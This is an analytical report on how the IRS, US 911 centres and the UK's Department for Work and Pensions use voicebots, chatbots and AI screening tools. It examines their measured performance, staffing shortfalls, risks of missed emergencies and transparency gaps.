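The IRS rejected both recommendations in the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025). It replied that the level of service measure isn't meant to show what callers experience, and that publishing wait times for its other lines would confuse the public. The second argument is weak because someone calling about a frozen refund needs to know the wait on that line.

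In January 2026 the IRS replaced the measure with an "assistor service rate", which adds typed chats with staff to the same formula. The change moved the 2026 result from 72.5% to 72.6%. The agency also planned to introduce a "customer response rate" by October 2026, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*. This rate would divide the calls, chats and paper cases that staff answered or closed by the total the IRS received. The agency could then no longer improve its score simply by moving staff from letters to phones, but someone who calls three times about one problem and gets through each time would count as three successes.

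### Fewer calls answered, longer waits

Subtracting the main phone lines' figures from the National Taxpayer Advocate's totals gives figures for the other lines, most of which deal with collection, underreported income and identity checks.

| | Main lines, 2025 season | Main lines, 2026 season | Other lines, 2025 season | Other lines, 2026 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to voicebots | 18.2m | 21.0m | 8.4m | 6.6m |
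| All other calls | 15.3m | 11.8m | 8.3m | 8.7m |
| Calls answered by call handlers | 8.9m | 6.9m | 3.5m | 3.0m |
| Average hold | 3 min | 8 min | About 20 min | 27 min |

The 20 minutes is an estimate from the averages for the main lines and for all lines. The IRS listed 30 lines as main lines in 2026, down from 35 in late 2025, which may explain some of the shift between the two groups.

Voicebots didn't make up for the missing staff. They took about 1 million more calls than in 2025, which at a 17% completion rate means about 170,000 more completed calls, while call handlers answered 2.5 million fewer. On the other lines, where callers already waited longest, voicebots took fewer calls than the year before.

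Averages also hide large differences between lines. The table shows some of the busiest ones in the 2026 season, without voicebot calls.

| Line | Calls received | Answered by call handlers | Average hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment plans and balances due | 3.4m | 31% | 45 min |
| Identity checks on held refunds | 2.4m | 19% | 20 min |
| Identity theft | 1.4m | 41% | 9 min |
| Individual income tax | 2.7m | 67% | 8 min |
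| Priority line for tax professionals | 1.0m | 72% | 8 min |
| Tax law questions | 598,000 | 78% | 4 min |

People call the payment line when they can't pay in full and want to arrange instalments. If they can't get through, they risk penalties or having the IRS seize their property. Setting up a payment plan is one of the few account tasks that an IRS voicebot can complete, and people can also do it online. They used their online accounts to create about 151,000 plans between January and the end of March. That spared some people a call, but 2.3 million calls to the line still went unanswered.

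The identity-check line serves people whose refunds the IRS is holding because its software flagged their returns as possibly filed by someone else. The IRS tells them by letter whether to verify their identity by phone, online or in person. The line's level of service fell from 29% in the 2025 season to 21% in 2026, but it was only 17% in 2024, so the staff cut can't be the main reason service is so poor.

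A filter that held fewer legitimate refunds would help these taxpayers more than a better voicebot, and could also prevent calls. The software held about 2.6 million returns in the 2026 season. The IRS released 269,000 of those refunds after checking its own records, without contacting the taxpayer, up from 24,000 the year before. Another 887,000 taxpayers had to verify their identity before the IRS released their refunds.

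Getting help in person has also become harder. Only 42 of the IRS's 353 local assistance centres were fully staffed in April 2026, down from 102 in the 2025 season, and the centres provided 38% fewer hours of help.

### Moving staff from phones to letters

The staff cut wasn't the only reason call handlers answered fewer calls. The people who answer the main lines also process letters, amended returns and account corrections. For 2026 the IRS lowered its level-of-service target for those lines from 85% to 70% so that staff could spend more time on this work. Collins had recommended the change, and she doesn't blame all of the longer waits on the cuts.

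The National Taxpayer Advocate argues that the high target wasted staff time. The IRS couldn't easily switch call handlers between calls and letters during the day, so it put enough people on the phones for the busiest periods and left many of them idle the rest of the time. In the 2023 filing season, they spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls, as much as 34% of their time on phone duty. Staff working on account adjustments closed an average of 1.21 cases an hour. She concludes that, at that rate, staff could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in the idle hours.

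That is the most the IRS could have gained. Idle time comes in short gaps between calls, and a phone line needs some gaps to keep waits down. In the invented example with 55 call handlers and 50 staff-hours of work, staff were idle 9% of the time and callers waited about a minute on average. Moving someone to letters for a whole shift also means losing the calls she would have answered. Still, 34% idle time is much more than a large phone line should need, and software that let call handlers switch tasks quickly would recover some of that time without lengthening queues.

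In the 2026 season, idle time fell to almost 333,000 hours, from more than a million the year before. At 1.21 cases an hour, the time saved should have cleared at least 800,000 cases. But the backlog barely moved, because unprocessed amended returns fell from 2.6 million to 2.0 million while other letters and account cases rose from 749,000 to about 1.3 million. Collins says the decision helped many people whose cases would otherwise have taken longer to resolve. That is plausible, because the IRS had far fewer staff and the backlog might have grown without the change, but the totals are not enough to confirm it.

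The lower target applied only to the main lines, so the other lines offer a rough way to separate the effect of the staff cuts from that of the choice to favour letters. On those other lines, which include both of the worst ones, call handlers answered about 14% fewer calls even though slightly more people were trying to reach them. The choice to favour letters doesn't directly explain that drop. The loss of staff is the more likely cause, although the IRS may also have moved people between divisions. On the main lines, nobody has worked out how much each cause added to the wait.

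### Where automation worked

Most people never needed to call the IRS. By mid-April 2026 it had received 140.2 million individual tax returns and processed almost 99% of them, about the same as a year earlier. It had to program more than 100 tax code changes with 27% fewer employees. About 98% of the returns arrived electronically, and about 98% of refunds went directly into bank accounts. People checked the online refund tracker 346 million times, up from 317 million in the 2025 season.

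Electronic filing has a much better record than the voicebots, and it uses older, simpler technology. An electronic return arrives in a fixed format and the software checks it against set rules, so nobody has to work out what the taxpayer meant. The software also processes the return, whereas a voicebot that explains why a refund is late doesn't make it arrive any sooner.

Staff process the returns that software can't finish. During the season, the IRS suspended processing of more than 14 million returns. Most of these suspensions caused no serious delay, but about 1.1 million people received their refunds later than the IRS's normal processing time, after an average wait of 5.5 weeks. More than 500,000 identity theft victims were still waiting for refunds or for the IRS to resolve their cases. These cases take an average of 600 days, and the staff who handle them spent 15% of their hours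 answering phones.

Automation also moved some of this work to a later stage. The IRS used contractors to scan paper returns, including 785,000 individual ones, so that its computers could process them like electronic returns. Employees who type in paper returns can fix certain errors as they go, but the contractors can't, so another employee has to deal with those errors later. The accuracy of scanned returns fell from 92% in 2024 to 85% in 2026. Over the past year, the backlog of suspended returns rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million. Identity checks and other problems caused some of that increase, but the National Taxpayer Advocate suspects that scanning contributed.

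### The collection chatbot

The IRS put a chatbot on its collection web pages in December 2021 to answer simple questions and reduce calls. The chatbot gives preprogrammed answers and doesn't use generative AI. TIGTA's auditors tested it in March 2025 by following 206 paths through its menus and typing 53 search terms.

| Test | Number tested | Failed or needed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Paths through the menus | 206 | 29 (14%) |
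| Typed search terms | 53 | 44 (83%) |

The menu faults included broken links and a tax form with no instructions. The chatbot didn't recognise terms such as "Debit Card" and showed its opening menu again. In some cases it printed computer code. The Spanish version had no search box. The auditors chose the terms, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails the public, but a payment chatbot should recognise "Debit Card". Someone who gets a poor answer may file a wrong return or have to call anyway. Whether taxpayers may rely on the automated advice is a separate legal question. The IRS says it has since fixed the links and the inadequate answers.

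After each session, the chatbot asked two questions about whether it had helped, then told people the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When the auditors asked for the results, IRS officials said they didn't collect or review the answers. Yet the IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that it already collects survey data on its chatbots and voicebots. The IRS may collect this data for other bots, but it didn't mention an exception for this one.

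People whom the chatbot can't help can move to a typed chat with an employee. The IRS kept poor records of these chats. One record showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. For 2023 and 2024, the IRS had 613,056 chats but 635,684 codes for how they ended, because staff had entered several codes for some chats and none for others. On those figures, 54% of the chats ended without a resolution, but the auditors said the data were too unreliable for an exact count.

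Cases count as "resolved" even when the employee referred the person to another part of the IRS. The agency nevertheless made the live chat permanent in June 2025 without having tested whether it worked. An internal document had credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found no analysis to support this.

### When a call handler answers

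TIGTA's audit of 200 recorded calls, also published in June 2026, found that call handlers were usually accurate and polite. But eight calls dropped before the taxpayer's problem was resolved, the handler hung up too early in five, and in nine the handler promised a transfer that never happened. All 22 callers had reached someone, so the level of service measure would count their calls as successes.

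TIGTA chose its sample to represent all 3.8 million recorded calls on the five lines, and estimates that about a million of those callers, or 28%, received poor service. The rate was 34% on the main account lines and 18% on the compliance lines, but neither figure is precise because each is based on 100 calls. The recordings date from February to May 2025, while the staff cuts were under way, so they don't show how service changed afterwards.

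An earlier TIGTA review found that 128 of 831 calls, or 15%, dropped or disconnected. The IRS says it would have to listen to the recording to tell whether the taxpayer, the call handler or a technical fault ended a call. It has therefore declined to track the causes, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, though it will keep looking for technology that could. Software that transcribes calls and flags those that end mid-sentence would be a sensible use of AI here, and it wouldn't have to answer taxpayers' calls.

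The IRS has also given about 12,000 call handlers an AI tool called Archie, which searches the agency's internal manual. Archie could shorten the long holds that TIGTA heard in 2025 call recordings while staff looked things up. The IRS could test this by comparing new recordings with those from 2025, most of which were made before such tools were more widely used.

### Losing the people who run the AI

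The staff cuts also removed many of the people who build, buy and check the IRS's AI. GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Most were for internal efficiency or for catching fraud and unpaid tax. Only 24 were for taxpayer services, and just over half of those were voicebots and chatbots.

Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Another team, which tested new AI tools for the chief technology officer, lost half and suspended its support for 10 of its 11 projects. The IRS later rehired some of the people it had dismissed, but officials said it assigned many of them to other work.

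The IRS has the same problem when it buys AI from outside. About 80% of its AI uses involve a contractor, and its procurement office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. The agency cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for the tool, who had valued it because they could improve its glossary of tax terms.

In August 2025, the Treasury's chief information officer told all technology teams to start using approved AI tools immediately. The IRS had no list of the AI skills it needed and no plan for replacing the ones it had lost, and its short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and audit staff. More than a quarter of the entries in its AI inventory lacked an explanation of how the project was supposed to benefit the agency. GAO warned that the IRS could start projects it can't support, or run systems without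 enough people to make sure it uses them responsibly. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify the missing skills and plan how to replace them.

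## US emergency centres: AI on non-emergency lines

Unlike the IRS, which cut existing staff, many of the local centres that answer 911, the US emergency number, have funded posts that stay empty, so the argument that a voicebot takes nobody's job is strongest there. These centres use voicebots only on their non-emergency lines, which people ring about barking dogs, towed cars and thefts from last week.

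### Why a shortage slows both lines

911 centres often answer the non-emergency lines of police and fire departments because they already have staff on duty day and night. In a 2025 survey, 79% of centres used the same staff for emergency and non-emergency calls, and only 4% used automated screening, according to EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout*. NENA, the professional association for 911, ran the survey with Carbyne, a company that sells technology to emergency centres.

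When an emergency call comes in, call handlers put non-emergency callers on hold to answer it, Captain Nathan Rowley of the San Diego County Sheriff's Office explained in Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*.

An invented centre shows how much difference a few empty posts make. It gets 40 emergency and 60 non-emergency calls an hour, and each takes 4 minutes on average. The total workload, a, is 6.67 staff-hours per hour, and emergency calls make up 2.67 of that (call this e). N, h and P have the same meanings as in the earlier Erlang C example. If a call handler who becomes free always takes a waiting emergency call first, the average waits are

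911 wait = P × h ÷ (N − e)

non-emergency wait = P × h × N ÷ ((N − e) × (N − a))

| Situation | Call handlers | Average 911 wait | Average non-emergency wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | 10 | 6 s | 17 s |
| Three posts empty | 7 | 48 s | 16 min 42 s |
| Three posts empty, voicebot takes half the non-emergency calls | 7 | 14 s | 42 s |

The formulas assume that call handlers finish one call before starting the next. Putting non-emergency callers on hold mid-call would shorten the 911 wait and lengthen the non-emergency wait. Either way, the staff shortage mostly affects non-emergency callers, and a voicebot that takes half of their calls almost makes up for three missing call handlers.

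The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED) and the National Association of State 911 Administrators surveyed 774 centres about their staffing in 2022. At 271 of them (35%), at least 30% of posts were empty, and 13 had 70% or more unfilled, according to *Survey: More Than Half of 911 Centers Face Staffing Crisis* (2023), a summary on the federal government's 911 website. The full report puts the average vacancy rate for 2019 to 2022 at about 25% (IAED, 2023). Centres with bad shortages may have been more likely to respond.

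Hiring has since become a little easier. In the 2025 survey, 74% of centres had open posts, down from 82% a year earlier. Only 4% used automated screening, so AI can't explain much of the drop. But new staff take a long time to train, and many never finish. Los Angeles hired 144 trainees in 2024. By late October 2025, 66 had fully qualified and the city expected another 28 to qualify by the end of the year, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2025).

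### Matching phrases to links

Arlington County, Virginia, built one of the simpler systems, and its operations manager, Timothy Kane, described it in detail. His centre took 78,552 emergency calls in 2022 and 264,414 on its administrative lines. Staff logged 24,097 calls about fire alarms and 19,318 about cars towed from private property, compared with 839 cardiac arrests and 320 building fires. The alarm and towing calls took up three hours of every shift, according to Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. (A PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a 911 centre.)

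In spring 2023 the county routed its non-emergency number through Amazon's cloud service. For about 30 days, the system mainly collected data. It told callers to hang up and dial 911 if they had an emergency, then asked why they were calling. Staff grouped phrases with the same meaning to train the software to recognise them as one reason for calling. They built a "workflow" for each common reason that had a useful web page.

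A new caller now hears the same question. The software compares her answer with the phrases for each workflow. If it finds a match, it asks her to confirm, for example, that she is calling about a storm. If she says no, it transfers her to a call handler. If she says yes, it offers to text her a link to the right page, and if she accepts, it sends the link and ends the call. She can opt out at several points and join the queue for a person.

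Arlington's system works from a fixed list of intents and has no separate check for danger. It relies on callers either to recognise an emergency and hang up, or to say something that matches no workflow.

The county recorded 74,601 workflow interactions between late May 2024 and mid-February 2025, about 285 a day. This figure counts calls that the system redirected, whether or not the linked pages solved the callers' problems. Administrative calls also fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, but AI may not be the only cause, because the county had also hired a contractor to take towing companies' notifications. If the contractor took over all 19,318 of those yearly calls, that would explain more than 40% of the half-year fall. The decline has continued, with nearly 16,000 fewer non-emergency calls in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before (WTVR's *Amazon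 AI helps Virginia 911 call center prioritize calls* (2025)).

AI systems for non-emergency lines can be very cheap. In April 2024, one in Monterey County, California, resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls without a call handler. It cost $1,000 a month or less, or at most about 34 cents per resolved call. In NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, the county's 911 director called this a 30% improvement in efficiency, but 30% is the share of calls resolved, and the share of staff time saved was probably smaller.

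### Voicebots that take reports

Newer systems hold a conversation and can take a report themselves. Many centres use Ava, a voicebot from the Seattle company Aurelian. It answers basic questions, routes callers, checks for emergencies and collects details for reports of incidents such as noise, harassment and robbery, according to the company's own *Refocusing on priorities by automating non-emergency calls*. This is much harder than texting a link. When a caller reports a robbery, the voicebot has to find out when it happened and whether anyone is still in danger, because a robbery five minutes ago needs a police car, while one last week needs a report.

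Centres differ in how they transfer callers to a person. In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, Ava transfers callers who say words such as "injuries", "weapons" or "crash" (Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*). In La Crosse County, also in Wisconsin, callers can ask for a person at any point (Police1). In Clark County, Washington, the voicebot passes the details it has gathered to the call handler, so a caller in trouble doesn't have to repeat them (CRESA's *Meet AVA*).

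Trigger words alone are a crude test. San Diego County's previous system, from a different supplier, treated "fireworks" as "fire". That mistake wastes a call handler's time, but missing a real emergency is more dangerous. A caller who says her husband "won't wake up" has used none of Waukesha's three example words, so the software has to detect the emergency from the meaning of the sentence.

### Four centres compared

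| | Fairfax County, Virginia | Benton and Franklin counties, Washington | San Diego County, California | Willamette Valley, Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency calls a year | About 600,000 | About 180,000 | Up to 400,000 | About 250,000 |
| What the AI may handle | First, questions needing no police, fire or ambulance; later, old thefts and minor damage | Questions, crimes no longer in progress, minor traffic concerns | Routing, jail enquiries, calls meant for another agency | Noise, parking, lost property |
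| When a person takes over | Caller asks, or the AI can't help | Trigger words, signs of distress, urgent or complex calls | The AI judges that the call needs staff | Caller says "dispatcher" three times, a gunshot, anxiety, or the AI can't help |
| Share handled by AI | Not given | 68% of 1,000 recorded test calls | 71% (supplier's figure) | 60.7% after about a month |
| Annual cost | Not given | About $120,000 | Not given | About $175,000 |
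| Rate of missed emergencies | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Fairfax County first tried its system in August 2025, in English and Spanish, for about two hours and almost 150 calls (WTOP's *Fairfax Co. pilots AI for nonemergency 911 calls* (2025)). By April 2026 the county was entering the programme for an award and projecting that it would manage over 600,000 non-emergency calls a year. The award entry, Fairfax County's *AI Assistive Technology for 9-1-1 Operations* (2026), puts non-emergency calls at about 60% of the total. The centre gets about a million calls a year, so the projection covers practically every non-emergency call. But the county had earlier found that only a little over 30% of calls to its non-emergency line were simple questions, so the voicebot might well answer 600,000 calls but would probably have to pass many of them to staff.

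The centre for Benton and Franklin counties had about 34 full-time staff when it was preparing to launch Ava in January 2026, and officials have said it could use 42. It gets more than 750 calls a day, 60% to 70% of them on the non-emergency line, according to Government Technology's *Tri-Cities in Wash. Turn to AI for Understaffed 911 Dispatch*. If Ava handled 68% of non-emergency calls in real use, as it did in its test, it would handle about 120,000 calls a year at roughly $1 each. Staff still review its reports and decide where to send them, so the calls it handles can take some staff time.

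Benton County Emergency Services' *Aurelian Call Assistant* also mentions a 74% automation rate and savings of about three hours a day. Both figures come from other agencies, and it isn't clear whether the three hours are for each call handler or the whole centre. A centre-wide saving would equal about half a full-time post, and Benton County's centre is eight posts short.

Accounts of the San Diego system conflict. The sheriff's office described a system that uses technology from the company Hyper and went live on 6 March 2026 after a year of preparation. Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls* describes a system that the supplier deployed in five weeks and that went live in February. The same document gives two figures for annual non-emergency calls, 350,000 and 250,000. Its 71% "deflection rate" is apparently the share of calls that the AI completed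 without staff, including calls meant for other agencies. Some of those callers had previously waited 20 minutes to learn that they had rung the wrong number, so an immediate answer is an improvement for them.

Willamette Valley Communications Center, which the Salem Fire Department runs, began its trial of Ava in March 2026. Non-emergency callers had been waiting up to 25 minutes. Assistant Chief Brian Carrara wanted Ava to handle at least 40% of calls, and in April it handled 60.7%, he told Norcross (2026) in *Have a non-emergency?*. When a local journalist tested Ava with a noise complaint, it asked several questions, then texted the numbers of two city departments and told the journalist to call them (Salem Reporter, *City testing new AI dispatch system to handle non-emergency calls*, 2026). A call like that saves the 911 centre time, but the caller has to ring another department, which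 has to answer.

None of these accounts mentions complaints from callers, but they come from the agencies, a supplier and news reports, mostly from around the launch. Faster 911 answers are the main reason the centres give for using AI, and Rowley would count saving even three or four seconds as a win, but none of the accounts compares 911 waits before and after AI was introduced.

### Missed emergencies

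The most serious gap in the evidence is how often emergencies are missed. Waukesha County's operations manager told Milwaukee Magazine that Ava was very good at recognising them, but even a small error rate can leave several people a year in danger.

Suppose 100,000 people a year call a non-emergency line and 1% of them, or 1,000, have a true emergency. A voicebot that detects 98% of emergencies will miss 20. Its designers can make it transfer callers on weaker signs of danger, but then it will also transfer more people who are in no danger. The table compares three hypothetical settings, which wrongly treat 5%, 10% and 20% of the 99,000 routine calls as emergencies.

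| Emergencies detected | Emergencies missed | False transfers | Share of emergency transfers that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 99% | 10 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 19,800 | 5% |

Going from the first setting to the last finds 15 more emergencies but adds 14,850 false transfers. At three minutes each, these would take about 740 hours of staff time a year. That could be well worth it to save lives, but it would use up some of the time the centre bought the voicebot to free up.

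A fair evaluation would compare the voicebot with the old service. Someone who rang the Willamette Valley line with an emergency could spend up to 25 minutes on hold before anyone found out. A voicebot that answers immediately and detects 98% of emergencies could be safer than that queue, even though it misses 20 in every 1,000. To find out, a centre would need to count the emergencies it used to discover late or miss because callers hung up.

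Testing on recordings won't establish how reliably the AI catches emergencies unless the sample contains many of them. Benton and Franklin's test used 1,000 calls. If 1% were emergencies, it contained about ten, and a system that caught all ten could still miss a quarter of emergencies in general. Centres could learn more by checking how often a call the AI finished was followed by a 911 call from the same number or an ambulance going to the same address.

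### The Copenhagen trial

AI had a much smaller role in the best early experiment on emergency calls, where nurses and paramedics answered and the software only flagged possible cardiac arrests. From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's ambulance service ran software that analysed calls to Denmark's emergency number and recalculated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. The experiment randomly either showed each alert on the call handler's screen or hid it.

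*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 5,242 calls. The analysis covered the 654 calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest and which met other conditions, such as nobody having started resuscitation before the call. Call handlers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the machine-learning alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

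Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the call handlers. It also raised more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the staff's own suspicions. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that staff had not followed the alerts and that more training might have helped. In the calls they analysed, staff without the alert already recognised nine in ten arrests, which left little room for improvement. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

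Later research has added less than might be expected for a use that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published from 2021 onwards and found only one other randomised trial. In that trial, software helped staff decide which patient should get an ambulance first when there weren't enough ambulances. Staff chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it, but the reviewers judged the trial at high risk of bias. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere.

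A later study found that common reasons for cardiac-arrest software missing cases were misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers reporting that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. Today's models understand speech much better than software from 2018, but a caller who wrongly says that someone is breathing could mislead any listener. In Copenhagen, a nurse or paramedic was on the line whatever the software concluded, but on a non-emergency line, nobody may be listening when the voicebot makes a mistake. Salem plans to have staff monitor calls and ring people back where appropriate, but that may be too late for a cardiac arrest. None of the 18 studies tested a voicebot on a live non-emergency line.

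### Posts nobody could fill

Centres nearly always promise that AI won't replace anyone. In Florida, the local station News 6 headlined its 2025 story about Volusia County's voicebot *Isn't here to take your job*. The Willamette Valley centre wasn't laying anyone off or cutting posts when its trial began. In Lake County, Indiana, the AI assistant Ava has handled more than 35,000 calls during what CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) calls a critical staffing shortage. The Salt Lake Valley's centre planned to launch its own assistant on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

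The promise is believable so far, since no report on these deployments describes a centre cutting its budget or staff positions afterwards. There is also a limit to how many staff a centre can cut, because it needs enough people to handle a sudden burst of 911 calls even if the voicebot answers every noise complaint.

But most of these systems are too new to have been through more than one budget, and "no layoffs" is a weak test because a centre with 42 approved posts and 34 people could cut the approved number to 36 without dismissing anyone. In the invented centre, the voicebot brought waits close to their fully staffed level with three posts still empty, which would make it harder to persuade a council to keep paying for those posts. Comparing approved posts, filled posts and overtime before the launch and two years later would show whether centres are losing posts in this way.

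Not every staffing shortage comes from a lack of applicants. In its award entry, Fairfax County rejects hiring more staff, or relying only on interpreters, as "not sustainable at the required scale". That sounds more like a judgement about cost than a failure to recruit, which the county does not claim. If so, the county is using AI in place of people it chose not to hire.

Other centres have looked for outside staff. Franklin County, Pennsylvania, agreed to pay $163,000 for four outside dispatchers to work up to 50 hours a week (Carey (2026), in *911 staffing crunch prompts Pa. county to hire outside dispatchers*). That is close to the $175,000 a year that the Willamette Valley centre expected to pay for Ava. Ingham County, Michigan, which has had chronic vacancies and excessive overtime, has considered both temporary workers and AI (WKAR's *Ingham County 911 Central Dispatch could use temp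 workers* (2025)). Trained temporary staff can also answer 911 calls, while a voicebot can answer many routine callers at once, even overnight.

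## The UK benefits department: sorting letters and steering calls

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses AI mostly to decide which of its staff see a case, and how soon, whereas emergency centres use it to answer the public. DWP pays benefits and pensions to more than 20 million people, many of them ill, disabled or short of money. One of its systems reads incoming letters and flags senders who may be in danger. Another asks callers why they are ringing and sends them to a team or a website. DWP has published descriptions of both systems but no evaluation of either.

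### From envelope to flag

DWP can process its own forms by fixed rules, but someone has to read its other post, which it calls "white mail", to find out what each letter is about. About 25,000 of these letters arrive each day, including pleas for help from very vulnerable people, according to Booth (2025), in *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*.

An official record, DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, describes how the system works. After DWP scans a letter, software turns it into text, including any handwriting, and removes personal details. The Vulnerability Scanner then compares the text with eight themes, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and financial hardship. If it finds a match, it adds the letter's reference number and theme to a daily list. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the right benefit team or to specialists, who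 can read the original letter and decide whether to act. If the scanner finds no match, a companion tool gives the letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address", so DWP can send it to the right team.

Both tools use BART, a language model from Facebook's AI researchers. DWP uses a version trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Given a letter and a statement such as "this person is in financial hardship", the model estimates how likely the letter is to support the statement. If the score passes a threshold, the scanner flags the letter. This saves DWP from training a model on thousands of real letters. But BART dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, and it may miss the indirect language that people in trouble often use. For example, someone considering suicide might write only "I won't need the money after Friday".

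Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior civil servant, told MPs in December 2024 that the tool moves vulnerable people "to the front of the queue" (Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024)). The official record has no figures for how long urgent letters waited before or after the scanner was introduced, so the time saved can't be calculated from it.

### Missed letters and wrong flags

If the scanner misses a vulnerable person, she waits with everyone else. If it flags someone who doesn't need urgent help, staff have less time for people who do. DWP doesn't report how often either mistake happens.

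Before launch, the developers tested the scanner on at least 15 made-up letters for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and made sure it got them all right. This is weak evidence, because a scanner that missed 18% of letters on a theme would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all 15. The developers had also used these letters to set the thresholds, so a perfect score is less impressive.

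After launch, staff reviewed the results every day and adjusted the thresholds, and DWP reports that precision (the share of flags that are correct) improved. But as with the emergency voicebots, fewer false alarms can mean more missed people. Suppose 250 of the 25,000 daily letters come from people who need urgent help. With a low threshold, the scanner might flag 225 of those letters and 495 others, for a precision of 31%. Raising the threshold might reduce this to 200 of the urgent letters and 124 others. Precision would double to 62%, and staff would save 33 hours a day at five minutes a flag, but the scanner would miss 50 people who need urgent help each day instead of 25.

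A letter that the scanner misses still goes to a benefit team, as it did before DWP had the scanner, so the writer may not wait much longer than before. The greater danger is that staff assume an unflagged letter is routine. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner might write only to give her new address, and her letter would probably be labelled "change of address".

Checking the daily list can reveal wrong flags but not missed letters. Random sampling would find missed letters slowly, because in the low-threshold example only about one unflagged letter in 970 is a miss. DWP could instead start with people it already knows were at risk. Its specialists for customers at serious risk of harm received 12,200 referrals in 2022-23, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP customer service* (2024). DWP could check which of these people had written in before being referred, and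 how many of their letters the scanner flags.

DWP has since extended the idea from letters to Universal Credit online journals, where an algorithm looks for signs of harm in the two million messages that claimants write each month (PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025)).

### What DWP told letter writers

DWP did not tell claimants that software was reading their letters. It concluded in an internal data protection assessment that claimants "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative", The Independent reported in January 2025. In its general privacy notice, the *Personal information charter*, DWP promises to make sure people know why it needs their information.

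DWP published its record of the system that November. Anyone can look it up, but few people writing to DWP in a crisis will search a government website for it. The record lists appeals as "N/A" because the tool doesn't affect anyone's benefit payments. That is reasonable for payments, but it leaves a person whose letter the scanner missed with no way to find out or complain.

DWP also states in the record that it identified "no key risk" at any stage, which is hard to accept for a tool that could overlook a suicidal person. The record lists an equality analysis but not the results. DWP says the data contain no protected characteristics because it removes them first. But disability is a protected characteristic in UK law, and the scanner looks for signs of mental illness.

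Campaigners had complained about this kind of secrecy before the record came out. The Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* objected that DWP's 2023-24 report gave no meaningful information about which technologies the department was using. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called DWP's tools "riddled with bias" in the group's *Government using secretive AI models in UK benefits system* (2025). Amnesty International asked whether DWP was cutting corners at the expense of vulnerable people.

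The clearest evidence of bias comes from a different DWP tool, which looks for benefit fraud. According to Big Issue, an internal assessment found that the fraud tool treated people differently by age, disability and nationality. This doesn't show that the letter scanner is biased, and being flagged for help is very different from being flagged for fraud. But the scanner could miss more letters from some groups, such as people who write in poor English. DWP could settle whether it does by publishing its equality analysis.

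DWP also dropped two AI pilots, neither of which handled letters or calls from the public. According to the blog post *DWP AI*, A-cubed summarised rules and policy for jobcentre staff, and Aigent was meant to speed up decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit.

### Who gets through by phone

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most of its phone lines itself and pays two companies, G4S and Teleperformance, to run the rest. National Audit Office figures for 2023-24 show that their performance differs.

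| | DWP's own lines | Outsourced lines |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 26.2m | 20.7m |
| Calls answered by call handlers | 17.3m | 19.4m |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 5.3m | 1.2m |
| Calls that never joined a queue | 3.6m | 0.1m |
| Share answered, by DWP's measure | 76% | 94% |
| Share of all calls answered | 66% | About 93% |
| Average wait | 15 min 23 s | 2 min 29 s |

DWP's measure leaves out calls that never joined a queue. Most of these callers found the queue full, and others rang just before closing time or failed to get through for some other reason. A third of calls to DWP's own lines went unanswered, compared with about 22% across both groups. UK Parliament's page on the Public Accounts Committee's inquiry wrongly applies the one-third figure to all calls.

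The companies answer faster largely because they get the simpler questions. Many of the staff who answer DWP's own lines also do the paperwork, as at the IRS. Schofield acknowledged that delayed claims lead to more calls. DWP also struggles to keep frontline staff, and new ones take time to train. It has permanently reduced the support jobcentres give Universal Credit claimants, after a shortage of staff to advise them (Public Accounts Committee, 2025).

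The worst delays were on the line for Employment and Support Allowance, an older benefit for people too ill to work. Call handlers answered 44% of those calls, after an average wait of nearly 27 minutes. They answered 93% of Universal Credit calls in under three minutes.

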